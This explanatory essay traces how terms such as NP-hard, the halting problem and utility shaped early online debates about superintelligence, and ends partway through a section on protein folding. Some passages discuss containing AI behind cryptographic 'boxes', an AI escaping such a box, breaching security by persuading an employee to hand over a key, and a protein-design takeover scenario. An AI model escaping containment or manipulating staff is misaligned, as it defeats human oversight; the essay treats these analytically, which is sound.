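# How borrowed technical terms shaped early debates about AI risk

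## The mailing lists and blogs, and how to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

The debate about whether artificial intelligence (AI) might become dangerous took much of its early shape online, years before any machine existed that could have settled it. From the 1990s to about 2010, programmers, economists, philosophers and self-taught enthusiasts argued on a handful of mailing lists and blogs about whether machines would overtake human intelligence, how fast that could happen and whether people would keep control afterwards. They had little technical vocabulary of their own for these questions, so they borrowed terms from other fields. "NP-hard" and "recursion" came from computer science, "singularity" from mathematics and physics, and "utility" from economics and decision theory.

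Each of these was a borrowed term, a word with an exact meaning in one field that people use in another without all of that meaning. When two people in the old arguments quarrel over a sentence containing such a word, they may disagree about machines or only about the word, and it is hard for a reader now to tell which from the text.

### Where the arguments took place

The oldest of the forums was the Extropians list. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to *The Subculture*, and the institute ran an email list alongside its newsletter and conferences. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes the members as techno-optimists, libertarians and transhumanists (people who want technology to carry humans past their biological limits). *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* presents a tool for browsing one surviving archive, which holds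 about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 writers over roughly eight years. Members discussed AI along with Mars, nanotechnology, politics and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, complained that it had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the means to do it, and too many poor posts. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. SL4 followed within a year; Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The initials stand for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META*, explained that a shock level measures which future technologies a person can take in stride. SL4 was moderated, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list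 rather than a "free speech" list, one that preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. That policy spares regulars repetition, but it can also let a word circulate for years without anyone defining it.

Hanson, an economist, started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. It was about errors in human judgment, and its early contributors included Yudkowsky and several other veterans of the mailing lists. Yudkowsky wrote long series of posts there explaining the basics, and in late 2008 he and Hanson debated the speed of AI progress there at length. In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, starting with his old posts. A year later, in *everything-list and the Singularity*, Wei Dai (2010) told his own mailing list that he now spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong.

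The same people appear repeatedly on these mailing lists and blogs, so they could carry a term from one to another. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* mentions a plan that Yudkowsky posted to three lists in January 2000. In July of that year he helped found the institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

### Who took part

Yudkowsky had no university degree and had taught himself the fields he drew on. Robin Hanson had unusually broad training. His faculty page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology, master's degrees in physics and philosophy from Chicago, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He was already prominent by 1995, when a portrait of the Extropians in the Ottawa Citizen put him first among their thinkers.

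Hal Finney had an engineering degree from Caltech and wrote encryption software for a living. CryptoCoinsNews described him as a long-time Extropian and a pioneer of Bitcoin. Bill Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked on ways to display scientific data. Matt Mahoney was a computer scientist known for data compression programs. Carl Shulman had studied philosophy at Harvard and came to the debate mostly through the blogs.

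"NP-hard" was a term from Hibbard and Mahoney's professional field, and "utility" was one from Hanson's, while Yudkowsky had learned both from reading. But degrees are a weak guide to who used a word loosely, because nobody had trained in the subject under debate, the future of machines far more capable than any that then existed.

### The claim and the doubts

Most of the arguments drew on an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good had published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, the better machine could design one better still, and machine intelligence would rise rapidly and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this rise an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would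 be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later readers took very seriously.

On the lists, the idea usually took the form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. In plain words, the claim was that an AI that could make itself more capable might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for people to notice and correct a fault in its aims. If those aims differed from what people wanted, the AI would prevail over them.

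Good's reasoning supports the first part of that better than the rest. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small or take a long time. If every generation added half as much ability as the one before, the improvements could continue forever without adding up to more than twice the first gain. Much of the later debate was about how large and how fast the improvements would be, although participants did not always put it that way.

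Hanson's main doubt came from history. In a November 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he discussed Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team introduced the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled group that set out to do this. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not overtake anyone. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should fare differently. Other skeptics thought that mathematics put some problems beyond the reach of any intelligence. Hibbard, by contrast, accepted that superhuman machines would be dangerous but disagreed with Yudkowsky about what goals to give them.

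### The replacement test

The replacement test is a way to find out whether two people disagree about more than a word. Both sides restate their claims without the contested term, then see whether they still disagree.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the careful version, which he called the "method of elimination". It starts from a disputed sentence S and a suspect term T. The parties stop using T and look for a new sentence on which they still disagree in substance. That disagreement must be part of the original one. If such a sentence exists, the dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least a substantive dispute lies close by. If none exists, the dispute was only about T.

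The phrase "part of" matters because people who argue about AI generally disagree about plenty of other things too. By Chalmers's rough criterion, the new sentence counts if reasonable parties would accept S once they agreed that the new sentence was true, and reject S once they agreed that it was false. He excludes sentences that do this only by settling how the word is used. In his example, two people disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, and both let the president of the astronomical society decide what "planet" means. They might end the dispute by finding out who the president is, without learning anything about Pluto.

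Yudkowsky had recommended much the same thing on Overcoming Bias in February 2008, in *Taboo Your Words*, named after the party game in which players must convey a word without saying it. Chalmers had by then tried his method on the word "physicalism" in a 2005 talk. He lets the parties replace a disputed word X with two new labels, X1 and X2, one for each side's definition. Yudkowsky instead advised avoiding both synonyms and new coinages, and describing what one would observe and what mechanism would produce it. His stricter rule seems safer for borrowed terms, since a new label can quickly pick up the old word's associations.

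Yudkowsky's own example is the old puzzle of the tree that falls in a deserted forest. Albert says that it makes a sound, and Barry says that it does not. In *Disputing Definitions*, a companion post, the dictionary doesn't settle the argument because each man finds his own meaning in Merriam-Webster. If they can't use the words "sound" or "noise", Albert says that the falling tree produces acoustic vibrations in the air, and Barry says that it produces no auditory experience in anyone. Each accepts the other's statement, and they can find nothing else about the forest to disagree on. They may still feel that something is unresolved. *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, attributes that feeling to the way a brain sorts things into categories, which can make a question seem open even after all the relevant facts are known.

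This dispute is verbal: the disagreement disappears once both sides restate their claims without the contested word.

The same two sentences can express a different dispute if Barry's beliefs change. If he holds that air does not vibrate when nobody is present, he and Albert would still disagree after the word "sound" was banned, so their dispute is real. A recorder left beside the tree would go a long way towards deciding it. Or Albert might mean vibrations and Barry hearing, as before, but Albert also thinks there were deer within earshot and Barry thinks the forest was empty of animals. Without the word, they agree about the air but still disagree about whether anything heard the tree. Chalmers calls such mixed disputes partly verbal, and he thought many philosophical disagreements were of this kind.

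Whether a dispute is about words or facts therefore depends on who is arguing and what else they believe, not just on the claim they are arguing about. Two people can argue over a claim about superintelligence because they use a word differently, while another two argue over the same claim because they disagree about the facts.

Some claims are too vague to classify as real, verbal or mixed disputes. In April 2000 SL4 subscribers were discussing a warning by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, that new technologies might bring about something like human extinction. Greg A (2000), who ran a software company, answered that people should extend their control of the universe through successive waves of automation while restraining its growth enough that it "doesn't dilute our essential humanity". He gave an example of the "social automation" he had in mind, a telephone service that did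 the work of a junior secretary, but no example of diluting essential humanity. Apart from that phrase, nothing indicates how much growth would be too much, or what a diluted humanity would look like, so no one could contradict the claim or really agree with it. In a verbal dispute both sides accept two clear restatements, but this claim has no clear restatement for them to accept.

People can also agree only on words. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of any group of futurists would say they expected AI within thirty years, and would congratulate one another on agreeing. He thought that if they had to describe what they expected to see without using "artificial intelligence" or words like "computer" and "think", they might discover that they expected quite different things.

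### Where the test needs care

In disputes over technical terms, one party is often wrong about what the word means. In an example from Chalmers, Sue says something false that she believes is true. One speaker says she did not lie. Another says she did, because he thinks "lie" covers every false statement. The second speaker is wrong about English, but the two agree on everything Sue did. "NP-hard" has a much sharper definition than "lie", and you can show from a textbook that someone misused it. Correcting the term doesn't settle whether the point they were trying to make about machines is true.

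A second difficulty is that a language may have no other words for stating the disagreement. If English had only one moral term, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers believes this happens only with very basic concepts, which the borrowed terms are not, and he offers the method as a rule of thumb rather than a mechanical procedure. Philosophers also haven't settled on a definition of a merely verbal dispute. *Merely Verbal Disputes* (Jenkins 2013) found problems with the existing accounts and proposed another. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) observes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response would be to declare it over. That is a good reason to look hard for any remaining disagreement before calling a dispute merely verbal.

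An exchange from November 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, contains both a dispute about words and a dispute about facts. Hanson had listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, and he called an innovation "unfriendly" if it allowed one competitor to dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe a machine's final goals and behavior. In his sense, a machine more powerful than all its rivals could be quite friendly if it did not go around killing people or ordering them about. Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence, which settled the dispute about the word. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and suggested several more, including one he called "recursivity". Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood "recursivity", and that he did not see why AIs should build on their own successes any more than human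 teams with tools do. That second doubt can be stated without a borrowed term, and it is about how machines would actually develop.

### What the archives preserve

Hanson and Yudkowsky could correct each other within the hour, but a reader of the archives has to work out what people meant from what they wrote down. A claim that looks vague today may have been clear to a writer who never spelled it out. Yudkowsky's email signature in 1999 warned that, unless he specified otherwise, he was not telling readers everything he thought he knew.

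Much of the talk took place elsewhere. On the restricted list of 1999, members were to treat every post as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it public. SL4 also held live chats. Subscribers to the Extropians list had agreed in its early years to keep their messages private, and the public archive goes back only to 1996. When Yudkowsky heard that nobody had kept the older posts, he compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. In *Re: Nextropians*, More (1999) told him to relax because he had practically all of them, from 1991 or 1992 on. A commenter on the browsing tool pointed out that a later archive of the list begins about a year and a half after the first one stops. Even the book of the 2008 debate prints only the authors' comments and refers readers to the original posts for everyone else's.

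The figure of 2,000 writers leaves out everyone who only read. Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, mostly lurked on the Extropians list, according to CryptoCoinsNews. We can't tell from message counts which side these readers found convincing. We also can't tell how many people held a position, since one person may have written most of the messages defending it.

The size of these archives probably makes the borrowed terms look more central to the debate than they were. In *SL4 in more legible format*, Ngo (2021) asked for a readable copy of the SL4 list, and one volunteer joined the messages into a single 128-mebibyte file, which crashed his web browser. Few people will read such an archive from end to end, so they search it. A search for "NP-hard" finds the people who used the term but misses anyone who made the same argument in ordinary words.

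## NP-hardness and the halting problem as arguments against superintelligence

Some people who doubted that machines could far surpass humans argued from mathematics. Many problems have no known fast solution, and there are some that no computer can solve. If designing a better mind were a problem like that, an AI trying to improve itself would get stuck, perhaps not far above the human level. They usually cited one of two technical terms, "NP-hard" or "the halting problem". Both describe real limits, but those limits apply to specific computational problems rather than to intelligence in general.

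### P, NP and NP-hard

"NP-hard" comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the input. Theorists count a method as fast if it takes at most some fixed power of the input size n in steps, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve this fast. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution this fast, even if it has no fast way to find one.

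A simple example is subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to zero. In the list −9, −5, 2, 3 and 13, the numbers −5, 2 and 3 do. Checking that answer takes two additions, but finding it by brute force means trying up to 31 selections, and each further number on the list roughly doubles the work. A list of 60 numbers has more than a billion billion selections. Better methods take far fewer steps, but on the hardest lists the work still grows exponentially for every known method.

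A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Subset-sum is NP-hard and also belongs to NP, which makes it NP-complete. Most specialists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast methods, a conjecture called P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. So calling subset-sum hard means that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method gives the right answer for every list of numbers.

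NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the inputs people meet in practice may be much easier. The subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, is NP-hard. But if the list has a thousand numbers, all between −1,000 and 1,000, a laptop can solve it in seconds by keeping a table of the totals it can reach. An approximate answer may also be good enough. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, cites the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities and is also NP-hard. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

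Hardness results also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't rule out exact answers at any particular size. Gwern notes that solvers have found optimal tours for traveling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. The theory also ignores constant factors, so a complexity theorist uses the same formula for a method's running time on two machines even if one is a million times faster.

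### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, you could write a program D that takes the code of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would halt when run on its own code, and then does the opposite. D loops forever if H predicts a halt, and stops if H predicts an endless loop. When D is run on its own code, whatever H predicts about it is wrong, so H can't exist.

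The proof that the halting problem is undecidable does not depend on an unproved conjecture, and faster hardware cannot get around it. That may be why it appealed to people looking for a conclusive argument. In December 2008, during the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, one reader commented that the halting problem proved that the idea of runaway self-improvement within 48 hours was bogus. Another reader had already brought up the halting problem, and Yudkowsky told him to stop posing as an authority on things he knew very little about. Neither reader explained how the proof was supposed to apply.

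The theorem itself was not in dispute. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* lists the general halting problem among the things that a closed computable system provably cannot solve. The two readers were probably thinking of an AI that rewrites itself and must predict how the new version will behave. Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953, showing that no program can answer a nontrivial question about what programs compute and be right in every case. An AI therefore can't vet every possible successor.

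The undecidability of the halting problem means that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, but an AI doesn't need such an algorithm to improve itself. Programmers who need guarantees write software whose behavior they can prove, and an AI could likewise choose successors only from the programs it can analyze, though it would miss some good designs. It could also test a new version and accept some risk, as human programmers do. The theorem gives a reason to worry about whether an AI's goals would survive a rewrite, but it doesn't limit how fast the AI could improve, just as it hasn't stopped people from improving software.

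People on SL4 had a similar quarrel over whether the theorem applies to physical computers at all. Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever, so a large enough machine could determine which happens by monitoring it. In practice this hardly matters, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

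An equation may also be called "unsolvable" because it has no analytical solution, meaning no exact formula for its solution, but a computer can often still calculate the solution to as many decimal places as anyone needs. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one reader took the lack of analytical solutions to some equations in quantum physics to mean that nobody could solve them, and suggested that an AI's own mind might resist improvement for the same reason. Another reader had already remarked that understanding reality doesn't require simulating it perfectly.

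A later argument used uncomputability more carefully. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why AI may not foom* pointed out that no general procedure finds the most efficient program for a given problem, and concluded that software improvements can take an AI only so far. The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from that premise. The same writer explained that gains run out because a program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. This limit would hold even if the best program were easy to find, though uncomputability means an AI might never be sure it had found it.

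### Mahoney's search for a test

Six months before the halting-problem comments, Matt Mahoney had used hardness for nearly the opposite purpose. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to SL4 of 20 June, Mahoney (2008) wanted a mathematical model of recursive self-improvement. In his version, the parent program alone decides whether its offspring is an improvement, but it's unclear how a program could judge something more intelligent than itself.

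Mahoney suggested using tests that are hard to solve but easy to check. A parent that cannot factor the product of two random 1,000-digit primes can still check the child's answer by multiplying the factors. His other candidates included subset-sum, proving theorems, winning at chess, and finding a shorter program that prints a particular snapshot of Wikipedia.

Mahoney then raised objections to the idea. In his example, an agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. The copy might reject the rules and kill its opponent after losing its queen. Even if both agents played honestly, they might one day solve chess, and then improvement would stop. Factoring ever larger numbers would avoid that limit, but Mahoney saw a more fundamental problem: "There are no provably hard problems." People believe that a problem is hard because many have tried it and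 failed, so an agent that solves it has shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than the people who failed.

Mahoney also did not think that a proof of P ≠ NP would rescue the model, because NP-complete problems have many easy cases. In the subset-sum problem, for example, the list 1, 2, 3, ..., n obviously has no subset that sums to zero, and adding −1 to the list obviously creates one. Similarly, people can prove that many particular programs halt or that they don't, even though the halting problem has no general solution. Mahoney concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

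He used the technical terms correctly, but two of his claims are too strong. Since the 1960s, theorists have proved that some problems need exponential time, including chess generalized to boards of any size. His remark does hold for the problems he needed, those whose solutions can be checked quickly. It can also be easy to choose a hard problem. Anyone can multiply two large random primes, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on such problems being far easier to set than to solve.

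The more serious weakness is that a child that factors better than its parent may be worse at everything else. Mahoney came close to this point at the end of the message. He considered a parent that invents its own problems and competes with a modified copy to solve them. He judged that the copies would on average be less intelligent than the parent, and that the contest would detect intelligence too poorly to make up for this.

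### Hard problems inside self-improvement

In 2011 a LessWrong commenter argued that NP-hardness might limit an AI's ability to improve itself. Circuit design involves variants of the traveling salesman problem, and managing a computer's memory involves graph coloring, the problem of finding the fewest colors a network needs if linked points must have different ones. Both problems are NP-hard, so an AI redesigning its hardware and software might soon meet diminishing returns. The commenter acknowledged that the argument rested on conjectures and that people tend to find their own field relevant to everything, and the comment amounted to a call for research rather than a refutation.

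Others replied that a system could improve itself by solving the many easier problems, and that hardware and software had already improved quickly. The history of computing supports them, since chips improved for decades while engineers used approximate methods on these same NP-hard layout problems. If present layouts are already close to the best possible, a superhuman designer would gain little from improving them, but it might gain a great deal from a different kind of chip.

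The replacement test works well on this exchange. Without the term "NP-hard", the two sides still disagree about something real, since one expects gains from redesign to shrink soon and the other expects them to continue for a long time. The term did little to support either prediction.

The computer scientist McDermott soon tried to turn the argument into a theorem. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that an intelligence explosion could happen if people created AI by an "extendible method", one that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012) answered in *Theorem (informal statement)* that no such methods exist unless P = NP.

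A reply in the LessWrong thread *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers?* disputed McDermott's definition of "extendible" rather than his mathematics. Under that definition, the program produced at each step must solve, in polynomial time, every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, and the size limit grows with each step. Chalmers's argument needs only systems that are more intelligent than their predecessors. Humans became more intelligent than chimpanzees without a fast method for solving every case of subset-sum. McDermott's theorem may well be correct, but it uses "extendible", a term borrowed from Chalmers, in a much more demanding sense.

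### Naam's calculation

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam brought the argument to a wider audience in early 2014, in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He said that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His main example was computational chemistry, where problems are still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Even the field's fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows with the square of the problem's size.

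He then applied this to AI. If designing intelligence is an N² problem, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, which is "not escape velocity".

The arithmetic seems to assume that designing a mind of level N has a difficulty of N², and that the difficulty a designer can handle is proportional to the designer's own level. A team at level 1 could handle a difficulty of 1. An AI at level 2 could handle a difficulty of 2, so its successor would have a level of √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% of 2. That successor could design only a mind of level 1.19, and later generations would keep falling towards 1.

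Naam's example contains a slip. The team at level 1 has built an AI at level 2, a job of difficulty 4. If a team at level 1 can handle a difficulty of 4, an AI at level 2 can handle 8. Its successor has a level of √8, or about 2.83, and is 41% more intelligent than its designer. Naam's second post does assume that a mind of level 1 can create one of level 2. It presents a reader's spreadsheet of growth under different degrees of difficulty, and Naam reported that almost any nonlinear difficulty made growth level off. With N², it levels off at 4.

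| Level of the designer | Successor, if a level-1 designer can build level 1 | Successor, if a level-1 designer can build level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

So under the same N² rule, AI research ability either falls back to the original team's level or rises to four times that level, depending on what the team could build first. A mind four times as good at AI research as the original team might matter a good deal, even if it never improved again.

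Both versions also assume that every designer starts from scratch and has the same fixed amount of time. If each AI instead built on the last one's work, going from level N to level N + 1 would take (N + 1)² − N² units of work, or about 2N, and a designer of level N would work N times as fast as a designer of level 1. Every step would then take about the same time, so intelligence would rise steadily without a ceiling.

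Gwern raised a simpler objection, that an AI can copy itself with almost no effort and so create a successor 100% as intelligent as itself. Gwern also pointed out that Naam held the amount of computation fixed, although an AI could acquire more. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) offered what he called a slight rebuttal. He praised both posts and compared the question to Drake's equation for estimating the number of alien civilizations, a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

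Naam's calculation has nothing to do with NP-hardness. A problem that a computer can solve in N² steps is in P, which makes it easy by the standards of complexity theory. Naam also uses N for a level of intelligence, whereas in complexity theory it stands for the size of an input, which you can count.

Naam also thought the difficulty might be exponential, as it appears to be for solving the traveling salesman problem exactly, modeling quantum systems, and some cases of protein folding, a problem with its own history in this debate. But the difficulty of these problems doesn't determine whether the next improvement in AI will take twice or ten times as much effort as the last one. That depends on the returns to research effort, and Naam assumed an answer, perhaps a reasonable one, that no hardness theorem could have supplied.

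### Which premises fail

Gwern also set out the general argument step by step. Most important tasks are NP-hard or worse. Any agent can solve only small instances of these tasks, so the best agent can handle only slightly larger instances than its rivals. This brings only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run. If this is true of every AI, then AIs together will change little. Gwern accepted that the conclusion follows but called each premise questionable or false.

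The claim that important tasks are NP-hard fails most clearly as an argument against superintelligence, because the proofs concern exact answers in the worst case, and practical work seldom needs exact answers or worst-case guarantees. People can also often change the task. If a warehouse robot navigates worse than a person, the owner can put barcodes on the floor. Gwern made a similar point against Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who had argued that the hardness of some mathematical problems would keep people employed. Myhrvold's own examples of AI's successes were chess and Go. Go on boards of any size is at least as hard as anything in NP, yet programs beat the best human players on the standard board.

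The inference from small tasks to a small lead is harder to dismiss. Gwern answered that faster hardware and better code can improve performance by several orders of magnitude. How much that helps depends on the problem. If the work grows as n², a machine that is a million times faster can handle inputs a thousand times larger. If the work doubles with every added item, the same machine can handle only about 20 more items. The skeptics are therefore right that enormous computing power helps very little with problems that require exhaustive search. An AI would need better methods, and we can't tell from hardness results how much better than human methods those could be.

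The premises about rewards are weak when agents compete. Gwern compared Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. On those ratings, Komodo would win about 94% of single games and about 99.8% of five-game matches. In business or war, too, a small advantage can accumulate over many decisions. An AI that was no better than a person at any single task could still transform an economy if people could run millions of copies of it.

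Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, raised the most important objection to this argument in a passage that Gwern quotes. If P ≠ NP, the limit applies to all classical digital computation, and plausibly to human brains as much as to electronic computers. It therefore does not establish how far apart their abilities could be. To defeat humanity, robots would not need a fast method for every problem in NP. In Aaronson's words, "they'd merely need to be smarter than us", with imperfect rules of thumb better than those evolution gave people.

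If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. No AI could ever have a fast method that finds the shortest tour for every large set of cities, however many times it rewrote itself, so any scenario that requires such a method is wrong. But the usual scenarios only require a superintelligence to plan, invent and persuade better than people do.

### Cryptography as a wall

A more careful version of the hardness argument appeared in April 2026, in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams (2026), who was there when Facebook started its AI research laboratory in 2013, objected to the vocabulary of people who fear superintelligence. He wrote that no theorem mentions intelligence, and that abbreviations like "ASI" only make it sound technical. Hardness has an exact meaning, and it applies to any computer program, however clever. He proposed that people who want to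 contain AI build the obstacles out of hard problems, as cryptographers do when they design codes. Even without such a plan, he expected naturally occurring hard problems to limit AIs, as they limit people.

Adams is right that "intelligence" has no agreed mathematical definition and that people often argue as if it did. He conceded that nobody has proved P ≠ NP, but said that all serious people studying the question believe it. The eminent computer scientist Donald Knuth has said he suspects that P = NP. Adams also uses "hard" in different senses in his general argument and his main example. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but cryptographers need problems that are hard in nearly every randomly chosen case, because a code would be useless if only a few messages were hard to read.

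P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee that any such problems exist. In 1995 the theorist Russell Impagliazzo described several possible worlds, all compatible with what had been proved. In one, P ≠ NP is true but typical cases are easy, so cryptography fails. In another, which he called Minicrypt, people who already share a secret key can communicate safely, but public-key cryptography, which lets strangers do so, is impossible. The problems behind actual codes haven't been proved NP-hard either. Factoring, for example, hasn't been, and most specialists doubt that it is NP-hard. Cryptographers trust such problems mainly for the reason Mahoney gave in 2008, that many people have tried to solve them and failed.

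In 2026 AI systems joined people in trying to break cryptographic schemes. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard one. Neither result affected a system in use.

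The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code, which recovers the secret keys of a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green was fairly cheerful about the trend. He wrote that the world was already replacing its older codes, so there could hardly be a better time to learn which problems are really hard, unless AI undermined all of them or the world turned out to be Minicrypt.

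Then in October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two standard assumptions about hardness. One concerned 3SUM, a relative of subset-sum that asks whether exactly three numbers on a list add up to zero. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The obvious methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. Theorists had long assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and had used the assumption to argue that other problems, such as measuring how much two tree diagrams differ, could not be solved much faster either. The new methods lower both exponents. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

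These problems were already in P, so the result does not contradict P ≠ NP. But it shows that a belief about hardness can be wrong even after able people have failed for decades to disprove it. P ≠ NP is better supported than the two beliefs that proved wrong, because a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for thousands of others, and people in many fields have looked for one without success.

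More reports about cryptography followed in early December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news headlines, lists an announcement by Anthropic that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, the codes meant to withstand quantum computers. It also lists a Washington Post report that technology firms were speeding up their encryption upgrades after the National Security Agency warned of an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics. These reports again concern assumptions about particular problems, not about P and NP. But Adams's boxes would have to rely on such assumptions, and an AI trying to escape one might be the first to learn that an assumption was false.

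An AI might not need to solve hard mathematical problems to break into a secure system, because intruders seldom attack the mathematics. Gwern reviewed what Edward Snowden's leaks revealed about the US National Security Agency, which intercepted computers in the mail to plant hardware bugs, stole keys, tapped private cables and exploited errors in common software. Gwern concluded that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important things that determine whether a system is secure. Hard problems can still be part of a sensible defense because they stop an AI from guessing a well-chosen key, though it could still get in by persuading an employee to hand the key over.

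### Where P versus NP stands

AI has not settled P versus NP. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), on 1 September 2026 OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six Millennium Prize Problems then open, including P versus NP. The effort grew to as many as 10,000 agents at once and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids. On 28 November, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described P versus NP as a major unsolved question.

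Settling whether P = NP would tell us less about superintelligence than many of the people who cited the problem supposed. A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm what most specialists already assume, and the limit would apply to people as well as machines. A proof that P = NP could matter enormously if it came with a practical method, and the LessWrong commenter of 2011 thought that an intelligence explosion might then be quite easy. But theorists also count a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps as fast, even though on an input of size 10 it would need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

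## Protein folding: whether it is NP-hard, and whether that mattered

The most specific version of the argument from NP-hardness was about protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Cells build the chain, which folds into a particular shape, often within milliseconds. The shape largely determines what the protein can do, such as digesting food or copying DNA.

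Protein folding entered the debate through a scenario in a 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky, in which an AI designs proteins, has a mail-order laboratory make them, and uses them to build molecular machines far beyond human technology. He called the first step cracking the protein folding problem. Many readers had heard that protein folding was NP-hard, which seemed to rule out the scenario. Yudkowsky later recalled people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve the problem. He had also thought this was the hardest step, and said he had argued only that an AI could choose proteins that fold in especially predictable ways.

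### Four problems with one name

People in these arguments used "protein folding" for at least four different problems.

| Problem | What you start with | What you have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice folding | A chain in a simplified model | Its lowest-energy fold on a grid |
| Structure prediction | The amino acids of a natural protein | The shape it takes in a cell |
| Protein design | A job that needs doing | A chain that folds into a shape that does it |
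| Physical simulation | Atoms and the forces between them | How the atoms move over time |

The best-known hardness proof is about folding on a lattice, using the hydrophobic-polar model. The model has only two kinds of amino acid, H for those that avoid water and P for those that mix with it. The chain lies on a square grid and may not cross itself. A fold scores one point for each pair of H's that are next to each other on the grid but not along the chain, and the fold with the most points has the lowest energy. For example, the chain HPPH scores zero when it is straight and one when it bends into a U, which brings the H's at its ends together.

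A computer can try every fold of a short chain, which American Scientist described as the great advantage of so simple a model. But a chain of 21 amino acids can lie on the grid in 897,697,164 ways, counting rotations and reflections, and each further amino acid multiplies that number by about 2.7. In 1998 Pierluigi Crescenzi, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that deciding whether a chain has a fold with at least a given score is NP-complete. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same for a three-dimensional grid that year.

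The model leaves out most of what a biochemist would want to know, including the shapes and charges of the 20 amino acids, the angles at which they join and the path the chain takes as it folds. According to American Scientist, it can't show how insulin folds, though it may offer clues to general principles. The theorem also covers every possible string of H's and P's, including strings that don't correspond to any natural protein.

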